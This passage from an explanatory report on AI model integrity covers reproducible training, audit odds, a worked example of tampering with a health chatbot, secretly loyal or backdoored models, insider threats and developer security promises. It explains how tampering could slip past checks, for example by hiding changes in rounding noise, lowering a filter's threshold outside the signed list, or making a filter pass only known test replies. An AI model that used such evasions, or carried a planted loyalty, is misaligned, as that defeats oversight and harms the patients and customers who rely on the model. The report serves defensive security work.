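Repeating a training run usually produces a different final hash, even if nobody has interfered, because computers round numbers and the order of addition can change the result. For example, a computer that keeps only three significant digits rounds 100 + 0.4 to 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, the total is 100.8, which it rounds to 101. Thousands of chips working together may add their results in a different order each time, and the small differences build up over many steps. An auditor can allow for small differences, but an attacker could then try to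 hide a change among them. Banerjee and Aarne call for research into training runs that anyone can repeat exactly.

Another approach is to record the whole run. At each step, a complete record would include the weights before and after, the data used, the random choices, and the intermediate calculations. For a model with a trillion weights trained over 100,000 steps, saving the weights alone at every step would take

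2 terabytes × 100,000 = 200,000 terabytes.

Saving them every 1,000 steps would reduce this to 200 terabytes, which is manageable, though the auditor would need more data to restart training from a saved point. The auditor could then pick one of the 100 stretches between saved points and repeat it. This takes 1% of the original computing, but if someone tampered with only one stretch, the auditor has a 1% chance of choosing it. Repeating ten stretches takes 10% of the computing and raises the chance to 10%. Those odds might deter an insider who fears prison, but they might not deter a foreign intelligence service.

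Even an exact repeat of the training run would show only that the developer trained the model as the records describe. It would not reveal poisoned data, because the same data would produce the same poisoned model.

### Five changes to one deployment

Suppose a health service runs a chatbot that answers questions about medicines. The system prompt tells the model to refer anyone who asks about changing a dose to a pharmacist. A filter blocks replies that recommend more than the licensed maximum. The chatbot goes into service as follows:

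1. The developer tests a saved copy of the model together with the prompt and filter.
2. An engineer lists the hashes of the weights, the prompt, the filter and their settings. Two people from different teams sign the list, and the signatures go into a public log.
3. When a server starts, its hardware reports what software it is running. A separate computer releases the key that decrypts the weights only if that software is approved.
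4. The server checks every file against the signed list before loading it.
5. While the chatbot runs, a separate computer repeats some requests using the approved weights and compares the results. It also regularly sends the filter dangerous replies that the filter should block.

Five different changes would have these results:

| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| Someone swaps the weights | Blocked if the files change, and probably noticed if the swap happens later in memory |
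| Someone edits the system prompt | Blocked if the file changes, but missed if other software adds the text afterwards |
| Someone weakens the filter | Blocked if a file or listed setting changes, and otherwise probably noticed through the test replies |
| Someone poisons the training data | Missed |
| Management approves a harmful change | Allowed, but recorded |

How soon the health service would notice weights swapped in memory depends on which requests the separate computer repeats. Say 1,000 servers handle 100,000 requests an hour, and the computer repeats one request in 1,000, chosen at random. If an attacker alters every server, the computer repeats a request from an altered server within about a minute. If the attacker alters only one server, which handles 100 requests an hour, this takes ten hours on average, and by then the wrong model has answered about 1,000 requests. Repeating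 one request from every server each hour would cut the wait to about an hour and add about 1% to the computing. Because the comparison has to allow for rounding differences, it could still miss a backdoor that hardly affects ordinary answers.

Other software could add text to the prompt, as happened to Grok in July 2025. To catch this, the health service would have to compare the complete text that reaches the model with the approved text, except for the parts that should vary, such as the date and the patient's question.

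An attacker can weaken the filter without touching its code, such as by raising the score at which it blocks a reply. If that score is in a database that the engineer left off the signed list, only the test replies will reveal the change. The test replies should vary, because an attacker could make the filter recognise a fixed set and block nothing else, much as Volkswagen's software recognised emissions tests. The health service also has to decide what happens if the filter crashes. Sending no replies is safer in this case, since patients can call a pharmacist.

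Poisoned training data corrupts a model before the developer signs it, so every check confirms that the poisoned model is the approved one. If someone later discovers that a data source was bad, good records would show which models were trained on it. Returning to the previous version may not help, because that model may have been trained on the same source.

Management may itself approve a harmful change. Suppose a drug company pays the health service to have the chatbot favour its products. Two people sign the new prompt, and the checks then protect it against anyone who tries to remove it. The public log shows that the prompt has changed, but the hash it records does not reveal the wording. If the health service also had to publish the text, a pharmacist or a journalist could read it and object.

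### Executives and other senior insiders

Banerjee and Aarne point out that senior leaders can often override security controls, pass off unusual access as a business need and influence internal reviews. In his May 2026 essay *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs*, Banerjee says he is most concerned about attacks by company leaders and states.

Banerjee nevertheless expects a planted loyalty to be easier to defend against than a bad goal that a model picks up by accident. An attacker would probably have an AI research system do the technical work and would have to instruct it in plain language, so a company can search its staff's conversations with AI for such instructions. A loyalty planted at one company is also unlikely to exist in another company's model, so a customer can have models from several companies check each other's work. Finally, only a limited number of people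 are likely to be the object of a planted loyalty, so auditors could test a model for loyalty to each one. Banerjee estimates about 25 high-priority names, plus another 500 to 2,000 if the list includes everyone with access to training.

These advantages are easily lost. An executive may be able to switch off the monitoring, or use a downloaded model that no company monitors. Banerjee thinks it more likely than not that one company's models will become far more capable than the rest, which would make cross-checking less effective. If each test were wrong 1% of the time, testing 2,000 names would also produce about 20 false alarms for an untampered model. Banerjee is not confident that the leading companies have the necessary monitoring and logging.

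*A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* recommends "zero-trust" rules for access to training systems that give executives no special treatment. A company could also give one of the keys needed for a release to someone the chief executive cannot dismiss, such as an outside trustee. The trustee might delay an urgent repair, so the company should be able to return to an earlier approved version without the trustee's key, unless that version has a known flaw.

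### What developers have promised

Anthropic has published enough about its security for outsiders to follow how its promises have changed. In October 2024 it listed the controls it planned to introduce, including multi-party authorisation for access to weights, records of where its software came from, central logs, and fake model weights to lure intruders. In May 2025 it narrowed the standard those controls had to meet, according to its record of policy changes (Anthropic, 2026). The standard had previously excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state, but after the change it excluded all sophisticated insiders and all insiders working for a state.

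Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect in July, says that once AI can automate most AI research, developers will probably need controls that stop even the chief executive from getting around the rules on using models internally. This is a recommendation for the whole industry, and Anthropic says it cannot commit to following such recommendations alone, because if careful companies paused while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace. That is a fair argument against pausing alone, but a much less convincing one against controls on executives, which a company could adopt without falling far behind its rivals.

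The company's own goals are more modest. By January 2027 it aims to have central records of all its critical AI development work, and to have AI search them for suspicious behaviour by employees or other AI systems. By July 2027 it aims to complete a "strong majority" of a list of security improvements. It has not published the full list for fear of helping attackers.

Anthropic also used to review a sample of its post-training data and rewards for conflicts with its constitution, the document that describes how its models should behave. Such a review could help detect poisoned data. Anthropic stopped doing it routinely because it found nothing that existing checks had missed. That was a reasonable way to save effort, but the review may have found nothing new because it was bad at detecting problems. Anthropic could have tested this by first planting bad examples in the sample and counting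 how many the review caught.

Other companies' promises are harder to compare because they cover different things. OpenAI's *Reimagining secure infrastructure for advanced AI* (2024) describes six security measures that the company believed would complement existing ones, but it is more a call to the industry than a set of goals with dates. xAI's promises after the Grok incidents were specific but mainly concerned its prompts. Google and NVIDIA staff helped create the model-signing format, but their involvement does not commit either company to signing every model.

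The law may make comparison easier. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* notes that California and New York already require frontier developers to publish a safety framework. Anthropic wants the law to require regular risk reports and independent evaluators as well. Its August *Risk Report* (2026) concludes that the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment is low. An outsider with access to the company's training records could judge that better than its customers can. Anthropic has promised a proposal by 15 December on how governments could support evaluators who work inside AI companies.

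### The cost in speed and money

Hashing and signing files takes few resources. Measures that require staff time are more burdensome, and the most burdensome ones change how researchers work. A researcher who tries dozens of small changes a day cannot wait for a colleague to approve each one. Banerjee and Aarne acknowledge that many of their measures would slow staff down, and say that this prevents companies from adopting them.

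Anthropic has been running some of its work in a prototype of an extremely secure environment to measure how burdensome such security is. In May 2026 it doubted that it could move its work to isolated networks within one or two years. By October it planned to run some models in isolated environments soon. A company could reserve the strictest rules for the final training run and the release and give early experiments more freedom, as long as nothing from those experiments reaches the final model without review.

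Developers sometimes accept delays. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Delays the Training of Its Latest AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (2026) reports that Anthropic put off training its newest model by at least six weeks to make sure it met safety standards. The delay was for safety in general, so it does not show that a company would wait as long for an integrity check.

Banerjee and Aarne doubt that customers will pay for integrity. Companies spend heavily on keeping a service running because customers notice at once when it goes down. But customers may never notice that someone has tampered with a model, and they cannot easily tell a well-protected model from a badly protected one, so a developer that spends more on protection may gain no extra sales.

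They may be too pessimistic about the cheaper measures. Companies developed model signing together before any law required it, and the fault that Anthropic found by signing its tokens suggests that integrity checks can also make a service more reliable. Banks and government departments might pay extra for a model whose integrity they could verify. The market seems least likely to pay for measures that slow research or limit executives, because customers cannot see these measures working, and the measures restrict the same people who would have to approve them.

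### Four recommendations to the US government

Banerjee and Aarne therefore want the government to do four things.

The first recommendation is to have experts attack consenting AI companies. Intelligence agencies would try to break into the companies' systems, and private specialists would try to poison models on separate test equipment to avoid ruining a real training run. The programme would start with one or two volunteers and could become compulsory in its third year for developers with large federal contracts. It is based on a 1997 exercise in which a National Security Agency team used only publicly available tools and still exposed serious weaknesses in military networks, as DARPA's Red Team later did in Boeing's helicopter.

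The second proposal is a set of voluntary standards from NIST with three levels of protection. The lowest should withstand about ten experienced attackers with up to $1 million, and the middle one about 100 people working for a year with up to $10 million. The highest should withstand 1,000 people working for several years with close to $1 billion. Banerjee and Aarne say that protection at the upper two levels needs more research. The market doesn't give developers a commercial reason to provide this protection, but government departments could do so by requiring a certain level when they buy AI.

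They also propose a centre where developers, data-centre operators and security agencies would warn each other about attacks. Companies would need legal protection to take part, because competition law may not clearly allow rivals to share details of data poisoning. Finally, they want government research agencies to hire three programme managers, one each for detecting subverted models, securing AI infrastructure and safely using models that might be compromised.

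The plan depends heavily on the government being trustworthy. Banerjee's later essay lists senior American officials among those who might misuse a secretly loyal model, and a programme run by intelligence agencies would do little to stop them. The results of the test attacks would be classified, with only anonymised lessons shared among the companies. This would hide weaknesses from attackers, but customers would not learn which developers had done badly. The government could at least publish which companies took part and whether they fixed the problems in time.
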